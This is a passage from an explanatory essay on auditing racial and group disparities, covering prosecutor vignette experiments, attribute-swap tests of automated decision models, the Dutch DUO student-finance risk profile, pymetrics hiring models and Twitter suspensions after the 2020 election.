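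So the data don't justify the broader claim that other causes drive the disparities. Robertson was more careful in the University of Utah College of Law's *Baughman Co-Authors Study on Prosecutors’ Race and Class Biases* (2020). He said that prosecutors "were not substantially biased" but that the study didn't settle the question. He still supports hiding race from prosecutors.

### Different answers to the same file

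Inquest's *Cracking the Black Box* reports that the prosecutors disagreed widely about what to do with the man. Only 3% would have declined to charge him, and nearly 80% would have brought more than one charge, with an average of about three. More than 70% wanted no jail time. Most of the others wanted less than 30 days, but some recommended up to two years. Fines ranged up to $5,000, though most were below $500.

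Robertson, Wright and Baughman (2022), in *Inside the Black Box of Prosecutor Discretion*, call this "wild heterogeneity". Decisions varied by region, but Baughman and Lillquist (2024) report that most of the variation was "inexplicable". Wright and colleagues found nothing in the prosecutors' experience, their offices or the reasons they gave that was associated with charging a felony. One reason for the variation may be that few prosecutors had binding rules. About 46% said their office had no internal charging guidelines, and another 45% said it had some but didn't require prosecutors to follow them. Nearly three-quarters worked in offices where front-line prosecutors made these decisions alone.

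This adds another way for a gap between similar cases to arise in charging records. Suppose a hypothetical office has some harsh prosecutors who would charge the man at the station with a felony and some lenient ones who wouldn't, and that none of them considers race. If the harsh prosecutors handle 20% of the Black suspects' cases and 12% of the white suspects', the records will show an eight-point racial gap in felony charges for identical conduct. Better measures of severity wouldn't remove this gap, so an auditor would need to know who made each decision.

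### From one survey to real caseloads

The man at the station had no criminal record and injured no one. He also didn't face a mandatory minimum sentence, and the racial gap in federal cases is concentrated in cases that carry one. An experiment that uses only his file can't show how prosecutors would treat a man with three convictions, or a suspected drug dealer when the quantity of drugs is in dispute. If race affects only some kinds of cases, the experiment could easily miss the effect.

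A file can also be so clear that every prosecutor makes the same decision, whatever the defendant's race. The researchers tried to prevent this by writing a case in what they call a "genuine zone of prosecutorial discretion". The facts could support either a felony charge of aggravated assault or a misdemeanour charge of simple assault. The prosecutors' answers varied enough to show that this largely worked, at least for felony charges, jail and fines. But 97% of prosecutors would have brought some charge, so the experiment had almost no chance of finding a racial gap in whether the man was charged at all.

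Giving each prosecutor more case files would help with both problems. If each of the 434 prosecutors had judged ten different cases, with the suspect's race chosen at random each time, the detectable gap in felony charges would have fallen from ten percentage points to about three. This assumes that the cases drew similar rates of felony charges and that the effect of race didn't vary much between prosecutors. The results would also have covered ten kinds of case. However, a longer survey would probably get fewer replies, and prosecutors who saw the suspect's race change from one file to the next might guess what the researchers were testing.

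The prosecutors who replied may also differ from those who didn't. Random assignment ensures a fair comparison only among the 12% who completed the survey. These respondents came from every region and from offices of many sizes, which is reassuring, but prosecutors who are confident that they treat everyone fairly may be more willing to spend fifteen minutes on a researcher's case. If race had no effect among respondents and a six-point effect among everyone else, the average effect would be more than five points.

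Prosecutors also knew that they were taking part in a study, but each saw only one version of the file, so no contrast between versions drew their attention to race. There is some general evidence that knowing a study's purpose affects responses less than one might expect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them what the researchers were trying to show didn't alter the results.

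That is only partly reassuring here. Mummolo and Peterson were mainly worried about participants who help to confirm a researcher's hypothesis, but a prosecutor who guesses that a study is about racial bias has a professional reason to take extra care to seem fair. Robertson attributes the null result to prosecutors being under scrutiny and working hard to avoid bias. If he is right, they may be equally careful at work, or they may be more careful in a survey than with a full caseload, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

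### What readers assume about the suspect

Prosecutors who read the same words may imagine different cases, because a file can't mention everything and they may fill in the missing details differently depending on the suspect's race.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a name to the condition that rules this out. Two versions of a vignette are *information equivalent* if they leave each reader with the same beliefs about everything except the feature that the researcher wants to study. If *Z* is the version of the text and *B* is what reader *i* believes about the background, the condition is

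Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0), for every reader *i*

Random assignment ensures that the two groups of readers are similar before they open the file, but their beliefs can diverge once they start reading. Dafoe and colleagues expect readers to assume, roughly as a statistician would, that features which go together in the real world also go together in the story. A researcher can check for this with a kind of *placebo test*, asking readers about background facts that should be the same in both versions.

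In one survey, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and were asked whether the United States should attack it. The text described the country as either a democracy or not a democracy. In the basic version, this label changed readers' beliefs about all ten background facts tested, including the country's region, wealth, religion and oil reserves. Telling some readers to think of the situation in general terms made little difference. Stating some of the facts outright reduced the differences on those facts and closely related ones, but not on the others.

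The best remedy was to add a chance event to the story. In one version, an assassin shot at the president of a fragile democracy. Some readers were told that the president survived and the country stayed a democracy, and others that he died and the army took over. Readers then had little reason to think that the country had been different from the start, and most of the differences in their beliefs shrank. This remedy can't be used for race, because no similar event can determine a suspect's race.

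In experiments on race, a researcher can at least state the facts that readers might otherwise guess. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on support for welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. When the file included a rating of the applicant's quality as a worker, readers' assumptions about the two women's work experience and criminal convictions became more similar. But readers still made different assumptions about whether each woman had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child. Adding too much detail tires readers or makes the case implausible.

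In the train station experiment, stating the man's job should have limited assumptions about his social class. When they explained their decisions, 62% of prosecutors mentioned his lack of a criminal record. Prosecutors had less to guess about his past than they would have with a less detailed file, but they still had to imagine how hard he grabbed the woman's arm and how dangerous he looked with the knife.

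In the earlier example, the file doesn't mention whether the suspect has a criminal record. Suppose that 40% of the prosecutors who read "Black" assume he has one, compared with 20% of those who read "white", and that this assumption raises the chance of a felony charge by 25 percentage points. Prosecutors will then charge the Black suspect with a felony five percentage points more often (0.2 × 25), even if none of them feels any hostility toward him.

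Those five points are still disparate treatment, even if the assumption is accurate on average. A Black suspect with no record would face a felony charge because other Black people have records, while a white suspect with the same file would not. A prosecutor who thinks a criminal record matters can look it up.

Even if information equivalence fails, therefore, unmeasured severity can't innocently explain why prosecutors treated the suspects differently. The failure does make the actual reason harder to identify, which matters to a researcher who wants to separate hostility from stereotyping.

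A difference by class would have been harder to interpret than a difference by race, because a person's job can be a legitimate reason for a different decision. About 10% of the prosecutors said they considered the man's finances, and a prosecutor who seeks a smaller fine from a fast-food worker than from an accountant may just be asking for an amount the worker can afford.

### Do vignettes predict what people do?

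Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from Switzerland, where residents of some municipalities used to vote on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto (2015) asked survey respondents to judge profiles of similar applicants and compared the results with the real votes. According to *International climate adaptation assistance*, a later study of Swiss public opinion, this kind of experiment closely replicates the outcomes of popular votes.

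Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian (2005) reached a much less favourable conclusion about employers. Black and white testers applied for entry-level jobs, some of them posing as people with a criminal record. Researchers later telephoned the same employers and described a hypothetical applicant with a record. Employers who said they were likely to hire such a person were no more likely than other employers to have called back a tester with a record. In the survey, employers also seemed equally willing to hire Black and white applicants with records, but the testers' applications showed a large racial gap in callbacks.

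Brauer, Day and Hammond, in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?*, argue that many people have drawn too strong a conclusion from the first of these findings. Employers rarely called back applicants with criminal records, so there were few callbacks for detecting a link between what employers said and what they did. Suppose, for example, that 50 employers say they would hire someone with a record and call back 15% of such applicants, while another 50 say they wouldn't and call back 5%. The first group is three times as likely to call, but a standard test would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. Brauer and colleagues reanalysed the published data and concluded that they couldn't rule out a strong link.

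Their criticism doesn't explain the other finding, that the racial gap in callbacks did not appear in the survey. This finding is more worrying for research on prosecutors because the train station experiment could mislead in the same way. Prosecutors might show no racial bias on an invented file but still show it in real cases.

The Swiss and American results may differ because the tasks differed. Swiss voters voted in private and, much like the survey respondents, decided from short written descriptions. The American employers met real applicants but answered questions about an imaginary one over the phone. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* offers another possible reason, citing a psychological theory that intentions match behaviour more closely when the person deciding has little at stake. Voters risk very little, whereas employers risk making a bad hire.

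Like the voters, prosecutors usually decide from written documents, and the survey asked them for a specific charging decision instead of a general attitude. But like employers, they bear some of the consequences of real decisions and have good reasons not to seem biased to a researcher. Neither study is similar enough to charging to settle how well a vignette predicts real charging decisions.

### Linking prosecutors' answers to their own cases

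A better approach is to survey prosecutors and then examine their real cases. Shaffer did this in North Carolina in *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline*, although the survey asked about prosecutors' beliefs and didn't include a vignette with a randomly assigned race. In the 2020 survey, 203 assistant district attorneys said how much they attributed Black defendants' harsher sentences to more serious conduct by those defendants, and how much to racial bias in how people perceive the same conduct. Shaffer linked their answers to their cases, and also studied 336,000 court records from 2010 to 2019.

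She begins with two men, whose names have been changed. Police arrested both for breaking and entering in the same county in the same month, and each had one earlier conviction for that offence and two for possessing cocaine. The prosecutor kept the felony charge against the white man, who went to prison for eight months. The prosecutor reduced the Black man's charge to a misdemeanour, and he got six months of probation.

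The same pattern appeared in the records as a whole. Among defendants with similar arrest charges and no criminal record, Black and white people were equally likely to go to prison. Each additional prior conviction raised the chance of prison by 9.0 percentage points for white defendants but only 7.2 points for Black defendants. This difference grew over the decade, mainly for prior convictions for possessing drugs or weapons. Police officers usually start such cases by deciding whom to stop, so Shaffer suggests that people in the courts had become more sceptical of policing.

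Court records alone can't show who was responsible, because judges and defence lawyers also influence sentences. They also can't rule out unmeasured differences in severity. If police had arrested Black defendants on weaker evidence, lighter sentences might reflect that weakness. The survey helps with both problems. Shaffer found that the smaller penalty for Black defendants' prior convictions appeared only in cases handled by prosecutors who blamed disparities more on racial bias than on conduct. Among prosecutors who blamed conduct more, Black and white defendants with similar files went to prison at equal rates.

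North Carolina offices assign cases almost at random among the prosecutors in each crime unit, so both kinds of prosecutor should receive a similar mix of cases, including any severity the records leave out. As in the masked-file trial, subtracting one group's racial gap from the other's removes the effect of the case mix and leaves the difference in treatment.

This is strong evidence that the two kinds of prosecutor treat race differently. It doesn't show that their beliefs are the reason, because the beliefs weren't randomly assigned and prosecutors who hold them may differ in other ways. Shaffer acknowledges that the timing of the survey could have affected the answers, since 60% of respondents took it in the months after the murder of George Floyd. But the prosecutors decided the cases earlier, so the mood of 2020 can't have affected those decisions.

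The subtraction also can't show which prosecutors treat similarly situated people alike. Suppose past bias has given Black defendants longer records than white defendants who behaved the same way. A prosecutor who responds to equal records equally is then harsher on Black defendants for the same conduct, and one who discounts Black defendants' records is correcting an error. If the records are accurate, the first prosecutor is even-handed and the second favours Black defendants. In both cases the second prosecutor uses race to decide how much a conviction counts, which is disparate treatment even if it offsets an earlier injustice.

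Shaffer's main policy argument is therefore that hiding race stops prosecutors from adding new bias but also from correcting for bias already in the file. Suppose white defendants average two prior convictions and Black defendants three. At Shaffer's rates, those convictions add 18 percentage points to the chance of prison for white defendants (2 × 9.0) and 21.6 for Black defendants (3 × 7.2), a gap of 3.6 points. If prosecutors couldn't see race and every conviction added nine points, the gap would grow to nine. Shaffer estimates that treating defendants with similar files equally would have increased the racial disparity in North Carolina's 2019 prison rates by 20%.

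How much race-blind charging would do this depends on the review procedure and the office. In California's second review, prosecutors see the full file and could still discount a criminal record they distrust, though they might be less willing to if they had to put the reason in writing. The effect would also depend on how many prosecutors in an office already discount Black defendants' records.

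Shaffer's results also suggest how the train station experiment could have missed real effects of race. The suspect in that experiment had no criminal record, and Shaffer found no racial difference in prison rates among defendants without one, whatever their prosecutors believed. If the suspect had had two convictions, some prosecutors might have discounted them because he was Black, while others might have counted them in full or even treated him more harshly. The average effect of race could still have been close to zero. Researchers could test for this by adding a criminal record to the file, asking prosecutors what they think causes racial disparities, and comparing the effect of race between those who give different answers.

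## Records of automated decisions whose inputs omit evidence

An auditor can run an attribute-swap test on a model by rerunning a case with the suspect's race changed. A prosecutor can't repeat a decision this way because they can't forget the case. How much the test reveals depends on whether the auditor has all the inputs the model received, and on whether those inputs included all the relevant evidence.

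### Rerunning a model on its complete inputs

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims for investigation, and an auditor has both the model and its complete inputs. Write f(x, z) for the model's decision, where *z* is the group signal and *x* is everything else the model receives. The decision is 1 if the model flags the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The attribute-swap test calculates

average of f(x, B) − f(x, A), over all the claims in the audit

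Unlike an analyst of charging records, the auditor sees both potential decisions in every case, so the test doesn't need subset ignorability. Unmeasured severity can't confound the test either, because the decision depends only on the inputs, and the facts in them are the same in both runs.

The inputs may include more than the claim form. For a language model, they also include the operator's instructions, any retrieved documents and any earlier messages. The auditor also needs the model version that made the original decisions and the cutoff that turns a score into a flag. A sensible first step is to rerun the original cases unchanged and compare the results with the logged decisions. If the results don't match, the agency may have updated the model, or the logs may be incomplete.

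Some models also give different answers to the same input. If a model flags a claim in 14 of 20 runs with one label and in 17 of 20 with the other, the gap is 15 percentage points, but its standard error is about 13 points. The auditor would need more runs, and preferably more claims, before drawing a conclusion.

### When the logs are incomplete

An auditor who has only part of what the model received faces the same problem as one with an incomplete prosecution file. Suppose the benefits model processes each claimant's written explanation, but the agency deletes the explanations and keeps only the figures from the form. Among claims with the same figures, the model flags 30% of those with a convincing explanation and 80% of the rest, regardless of group. If 40% of Group A's claims and 20% of Group B's have a convincing explanation, the model will flag 60% of Group A's claims and 70% of Group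 B's. A comparison that adjusts for the recorded figures would show a ten-point gap even though the model does not use group membership.

Running the attribute-swap test on the remaining figures wouldn't fully solve the problem of missing evidence, because the model would be deciding a different case from the original. Without an explanation, it might rely more on the group signal, as a prosecutor might make more assumptions about a suspect when the file contains little information.

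Access to the model still helps with sensitivity analysis. The auditor can add sample explanations to claims and rerun them to measure how strongly the missing factor affects decisions. If a convincing explanation lowers the chance of a flag by 50 points, such explanations would have to be 20 points more common in Group A's claims to account for the ten-point gap. The auditor then only has to judge whether a difference of that size is plausible.

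An agency can also prevent the problem by keeping the inputs, since everything a model receives is already in digital form.

### When the model never received the evidence

Better logs don't help if the evidence never reached the model. Suppose 200 benefit claims, 100 from each group, have identical recorded inputs, including the same mismatch between declared income and tax records. Some claimants have a letter from their employer explaining that the payroll office recorded a payment in the wrong month, but the agency's form has nowhere to attach it.

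| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with identical recorded inputs | 100 | 100 |
| Claims the model flags | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged claims that the letter would have cleared | 20 | 60 |
| Flagged claims that would still look improper | 80 | 40 |

The attribute-swap test gives zero because the model flags every claim under either label. The adjusted comparison also gives zero because the model flags the same share of identical records from each group. Both results are correct, but the model wrongly flags 20 people in Group A and 60 in Group B.

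Giving the auditor the letters wouldn't change the adjusted comparison, because the model flags everyone in both groups, with or without a letter. The false positive rate, which is the share of blameless people whom the model flags, is also 100% for each group. The model harms Group B more because a larger share of its members are blameless, which the form doesn't record. To see this, the auditor has to compare the share of each group's flags that are wrong, which is 20% for Group A and 60% for Group B.

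Even the agency's investigation results may not show the difference. If investigators look only at the same tax records, they will confirm all 200 flags.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact or measurement error

The gap arises from measurement error, because the income mismatch is a fairly good sign of an improper claim in Group A but a poor one in Group B. The agency may still be discriminating, since an agency can be responsible for relying on a poor measure.

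The model's decisions aren't disparate treatment, because changing a person's group would not change them. Disparate impact is a better description if the agency has no good reason for leaving out the letters. Asking for a letter takes little effort, so the agency would struggle to justify the omission. It would have a stronger case if the missing evidence could only come from a long interview with every claimant.

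A legal claim could still be difficult. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) explains that American lawyers usually challenge automated decisions as disparate impact because attributing intent to a model is hard. Such a claim normally starts from a difference in outcomes, but the model flags both groups equally often. A claimant would have to persuade the court to compare wrongful flags instead.

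Cen and colleagues also propose a way for claimants to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists using less data and computing power. The claimant trains as few as seven small models on a sample of the developer's data and uses them to estimate the best combinations of accuracy and equal outcomes that a full-sized model could achieve. This could help when a developer has made poor use of its data, but it would not help here, because the outcomes are already equal by the measure Cen and colleagues use, and the better alternative is to collect a document that isn't in the data.

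Using group membership as an input could make the model more accurate, but the model would then treat people with identical records differently because of their group. Suppose the agency wants to flag claims that are more likely than not to be improper. A model given each person's group would flag all 100 of Group A's claims, which each have an 80% chance of being improper, and none of Group B's, which each have a 40% chance. This would eliminate the 60 wrongful flags in Group B but miss 40 improper claims. Collecting the letters would avoid both wrongful flags and missed claims.

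The agency's reasons also matter. If it chose the income mismatch as a criterion to investigate more people from Group B, that choice would be disparate treatment, even though the model applied the criterion equally. Lenders who practised redlining similarly used neighbourhood as a proxy for race. If the agency chose the criterion to detect fraud, it would not have treated anyone differently because of group, though the effect could be the same.

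What the agency does after it learns about the gap also matters. An agency can know that a system harms one group more without wanting it to. But if it knows about the letters and still refuses to collect them, it can no longer say that it was unaware of a better alternative. If it had quickly fixed a similar problem affecting Group A, its refusal would also be evidence of disparate treatment by the people running the system.

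### When group membership is not an input

When the model receives no group signal, the attribute-swap test has nothing to swap, so its result is zero however closely the other inputs track group membership.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, resets protected characteristics and a list of close proxies to values associated with the advantaged group, then scores the applicant again and flags any decision that changes. The method also ranks the flagged decisions for human review, which is more useful to a rejected applicant than an average for the whole group.

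Deciding which features to list as proxies is difficult. Barach acknowledges that the method misses any proxies the auditor leaves off the list, and that features on the "merit" side also carry information about group membership. In tests on public data, correcting the flagged decisions reduced the gap between groups but did not eliminate it. Barach also reports that the size of the score change identified biased decisions very accurately, with a result of 0.963 out of 1. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the study defines a biased decision as one that the same change of inputs would reverse.

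*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes two methods that don't require changing the inputs. One, CONDOR, takes a ranking of people and removes whatever the recorded features can predict from both the ranking and group membership. It then tests whether the remainders are related. This is a flexible form of adjusted comparison, so it can detect residual bias, but unmeasured severity can still distort its results, and it would find nothing in the benefits example.

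The other method measures how much each feature contributed to each decision and tests whether a second model can predict each person's group from those contributions. It can detect a model that produces equal overall outcomes by favouring a group on one feature and penalising it on another. However, it can also falsely indicate disparate treatment when the groups differ in a legitimate factor. In the "milder cases" world from the beginning, severity would contribute differently to the two groups' decisions even though the prosecutor applied the same standard to everyone.

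These methods are useful additions to an audit, but neither can recover a fact that nobody recorded. To account for such a fact, an auditor still needs sensitivity analysis, a design in which its effect cancels out, or new evidence.

### The Dutch student-finance risk profile

A Dutch government agency provides a real example of several of these problems. From 2012 to 2023, the student-finance agency DUO used a formula to help decide which students to investigate. Students who lived away from their parents could receive an extra grant, and DUO wanted to find those who were really still living at home. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

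risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment)

The education factor ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for students at the two lowest levels of vocational education. Younger students and those registered close to their parents generally received more points. The adjustment depended on discrepancies in age records and how long the student had lived away. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

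For example, a 19-year-old registered six kilometres from their parents received 65 points. With no adjustment, the score would be 78 for a student at the lowest vocational levels and 52 for a university student, so only the vocational student would count as high risk. The formula included no direct evidence of where either student slept.

It also contained nothing about ethnicity or country of birth, so an attribute-swap test would have found no effect for any student, and an adjusted comparison of students with identical inputs would have found no gap in their scores. According to Privacy Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak*, DUO did not record students' migration background.

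The auditors needed outside data to see the disparity. Statistics Netherlands supplied counts of students by background for each part of the process, without identifying individuals. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, used these figures to study 248,650 students who received the grant in 2014. About 22% had a non-European migration background, meaning they or at least one parent had been born outside Europe. The formula rated these students high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin.

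Education was one of the main reasons. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of those at the lowest vocational levels but only 13% of those at university. Distance also contributed, because students with a non-European background more often lived near their parents. Age had the opposite effect, since they tended to be older and the formula gave older students fewer points.

If DUO didn't know where a student's parents lived, the formula scored the student zero. Students born outside Europe were especially likely to be scored this way, partly because DUO often had no record of their parents. In 2019, when this was even more common, the formula rated students with a non-European background high risk slightly less often than students of Dutch origin. An auditor who looked only at that overall rate could have missed that children of non-European migrants still received higher scores.

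#### Were the criteria justified?

DUO had checked two random samples of students, which allowed the auditors to test whether its criteria predicted misuse. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the group's first report, found misuse among 3.6% of 387 students in 2014 and 3.8% of 293 students in 2017. Some distance categories were consistently related to misuse. The evidence for age was insufficient, and education was related to misuse in only one sample. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, the minister accepted that education had not been a justified criterion.

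The samples were too small to show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. If the 2014 sample resembled the whole population, it included about 85 of these students and about 14 cases of misuse in total. The margin of error on the difference in misuse rates between these students and all others would be about 4.5 percentage points, larger than the average misuse rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 3% and 6%, DUO would have needed a random sample of about 2,600 students. That is close to the 2,810 students it selected for checks from the 2014 population.

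The figures from targeted checks can't fill this gap. DUO found misuse in 38.9% of targeted checks in 2014, but it had chosen those students because it considered them suspicious. A large number of confirmed cases in one group could reflect more misuse, more checks or both.

#### What staff added

The formula only produced a list, from which DUO staff chose whom to investigate. The disparity grew at this stage. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be checked as students of Dutch origin. Even among students the formula had rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be checked.

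This second figure doesn't establish disparate treatment by staff, because the risk categories were broad and staff had information that the auditors' data lacked. Staff considered how many people lived at an address relative to its size and whether the student was registered with relatives. They also followed instructions to look closely at students living near their parents, which counted distance twice because the formula had already used it. In 2014, students who shared a postcode with their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to receive a home visit.

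Another rule excluded student houses from visits. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) reported that staff thought fraud was less likely in these houses, and that students with a migration background were less likely to live there. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, but it did not investigate how the disparity in manual selection arose.

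Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that it was already known in 2010 that staff mainly selected vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch. This was disparate treatment if staff used the surnames to choose, but using distance and education could also have produced the same pattern. DUO did not change the model in response to what was known.

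Human review can close a gap between groups or make it worse. In the invented benefits example, the model wrongly flagged 20 people in Group A and 60 in Group B. Reviewers who asked every flagged claimant for a letter would clear all 80. But if they obtained letters from only 10 of the 20 in Group A and 15 of the 60 in Group B, 10 and 45 people would remain wrongly flagged, and Group B would have four and a half times as many errors as Group A, up from three times as many. An audit of the model alone would miss both the drop in errors and the growing imbalance.

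#### What the results leave open

Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to face a check, and three times as likely to receive a home visit that found no misuse. The second figure is strong evidence that the system placed a heavier burden on them. Together, however, the figures imply that a smaller share of their checks ended without a finding of misuse, so a simple outcome test would suggest that DUO had required stronger grounds for investigating them.

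That conclusion would be risky because of infra-marginality. The findings might also reflect bias during the visits, which Algorithm Audit could not examine. The auditors had good evidence of an unequal burden, but not of how much misuse an equally thorough check of every student would have revealed.

Holstege and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could have noticed the problem without data on migration background. Their software sorted students into clusters with different rates of high-risk scores. The formula rated about 50% of students high risk in the cluster with the highest rate and 3% in the cluster with the lowest. They then used the national statistics to estimate that 41% of students in the highest-rate cluster and 10% in the lowest-rate cluster had a non-European background.

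The software could help an agency decide where to investigate. But it formed the clusters from education, age and distance, which the formula also used, so differences in their scores were to be expected. The researchers needed the outside data to connect the clusters to migration background, and neither the software nor that data showed whether the higher scores were justified. The actual results of manual checks were available for only 3,179 students.

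The government apologised in March 2024 and later announced €61 million in compensation. DUO had by then stopped using the risk profile and switched to random checks.

### Hiring models that never receive an applicant's race

A much larger study of hiring software, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), found disparities even though the models didn't use race. It used records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games from the company pymetrics that were meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model for each position then used their game play to recommend them or not. Employers usually rejected applicants the model did not recommend.

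The researchers applied a rule of thumb from American employment law. A position showed *adverse impact* if the models recommended one racial group less than 80% as often as the most favoured group and the difference was statistically significant. With all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90, which would pass the 80% threshold.

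But combining positions can hide differences between particular jobs. Among positions with enough data to analyze separately, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants'. The figures account for the apparent disparities that testing hundreds of positions will produce by chance. They exclude the roughly 60% of applicants who did not report their race.

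The study establishes a disparity in recommendations, but not disparate treatment. The models received no race or name, so swapping either would not have changed their recommendations. Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. One possible explanation for the disparity is that those employees had an unusual style of play for reasons unrelated to their ability. The model could then have favored applicants with that style and disadvantaged a group in which it was less common. The researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased, according to Stanford University's summary of the research (2026).

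The most important missing evidence is how well the applicants would have done the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of this or of how well the models predicted it, so their records can't show how much of the disparity, if any, was justified.

Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for other applications over the next 330 days. If the games misrepresented someone's ability, the same error could affect that person's applications to several employers. The study found that among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent, though some of these people may have been poor candidates for every job.

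Because the models always gave the same answer to the same game results, the researchers could examine what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. Pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 of them. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. A similar study of human recruiters would be impractical because hundreds of employers would have to judge the same thousand people. The results still could not show which recommendations were right.

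### Comparisons that can reveal missing evidence

Some designs that researchers use to study prosecutors also work well for automated systems, and a change in the cutoff is one opportunity to use them. Suppose an agency lowers its cutoff for flagging claims from 70 to 60, which adds 200 claims from each group. If full investigations clear 80 of the new cases from Group A and 140 from Group B, a score between 60 and 70 is a much weaker sign of an improper claim in Group B. This comparison concentrates on borderline cases, unlike an ordinary outcome test. A narrower range of scores would make it more convincing.

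An auditor can also look for unusual clustering just above a cutoff, as Tuttle did with drug quantities. The staff who enter a formula's inputs can sometimes adjust them. If a caseworker knows that a score of 60 triggers an investigation, a sudden excess of Group B's cases at 60 or 61 could be a sign of selective data entry, which an attribute-swap test would miss.

A gradual rollout offers a different comparison. Suppose half of an agency's offices adopt a model this year and the rest next year. In the first half, the gap in wrongful flags between the groups rises from 4 to 10 percentage points. In the other half, which still uses human judgement, it rises from 4 to 6. The model's estimated effect is the extra increase:

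(10 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 4 points

Unmeasured severity cancels out if, without the new system, the gap would have changed by the same amount in both sets of offices. Choosing the order of adoption at random makes this more plausible. However, the calculation measures the effect of replacing the old process, so a model could reduce the gap and still treat people differently because of their group. The agency also has to find wrongful flags in the same way in every office. If the new system comes with more thorough investigations, the agency could find more wrongful flags even if the system doesn't make more of them.

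#### Reviewing a random sample in full

The most direct solution is to choose some cases at random and collect the evidence the model didn't receive. In the benefits example, an auditor could ask a random sample of flagged claimants for documents that might explain the mismatch. Reviewers who don't know the claimants' groups or the model's scores could then decide which claims were improper.

The random choice is essential. Suppose staff investigate 50 of the 100 flagged claims from each group and clear 10 from Group A and 30 from Group B. If they chose the claims themselves, the other 50 in each group could include anywhere from 0 to 50 wrongful flags. The total number of wrongful flags could then be 10 to 60 for Group A and 30 to 80 for Group B, so the auditor couldn't be sure which group had more. If they chose at random, the best estimates of the totals would be 20 for Group A and 60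 for Group B.

An auditor can detect a large difference with a small sample. If 20% of Group A's flags and 60% of Group B's were wrong across a large caseload, reviewing 25 from each group would usually be enough to detect the gap. The auditor would need to review about 1,100 from each group to distinguish 20% from 25%.

The sample should include claims that the model didn't flag. Otherwise the agency learns nothing about the improper claims the model missed (the problem of selective labels), and a model could appear fair while missing fraud mainly in one group. Reviewing unflagged claims burdens people whom nobody suspects, so it makes sense to start with documents and phone calls rather than home visits.

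Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, human staff also decide a random sample of cases, and in 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as this random selection. That comparison measures how useful the model is overall. To use the same sample for a discrimination audit, the department would also have to compare error rates between groups and make sure that staff sought evidence beyond the model's inputs. If staff relied on the same incomplete records, they could repeat the model's mistakes and make them look confirmed.

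## Content moderation records and tests

Social networks use software and human reviewers to remove posts and suspend accounts. American conservatives have long accused the platforms of political bias. Outsiders checking this accusation face the same difficulty as researchers who study prosecutors, because they can see that a platform punished one group more often but not everything the group did.

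### Twitter suspensions after the 2020 election

The closest parallel to a study of charging decisions is *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and three colleagues. They began with 100,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags about the U.S. presidential election in October 2020 and randomly chose 9,000, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

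The researchers then looked for a difference in behaviour that might explain the gap. They asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, ranging from mainstream outlets to fake news. Because many conservatives consider fact-checkers biased, the researchers also used ratings from ordinary Americans. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that this panel had 970 members, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. With either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. It had also shared far more of them according to the Republicans' ratings alone.

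The researchers also simulated politically neutral policies. In one simulation, every low-quality link carried a 1% chance of suspension, whoever shared it. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, a commentary that quotes the paper at length, reports that this policy would suspend 2.41 times as many Trump users as Biden users.

It might seem that neutral enforcement accounts for a ratio of 2.41 and that bias must account for the rest of the 4.4, but the simulation can't support that. Under this policy, the chance of suspending someone who shares *n* low-quality links is

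1 − 0.99ⁿ

Someone who shares 10 links has a 9.6% chance of suspension, and someone who shares 40 has a 33% chance, 3.5 times as high. For 50 and 200 links, also a fourfold difference, the chances are 39% and 87%, a ratio of only 2.2. A different penalty would also change the ratio. The simulation shows that a neutral rule can produce a large gap, but not how large a gap Twitter's actual rules should have produced.

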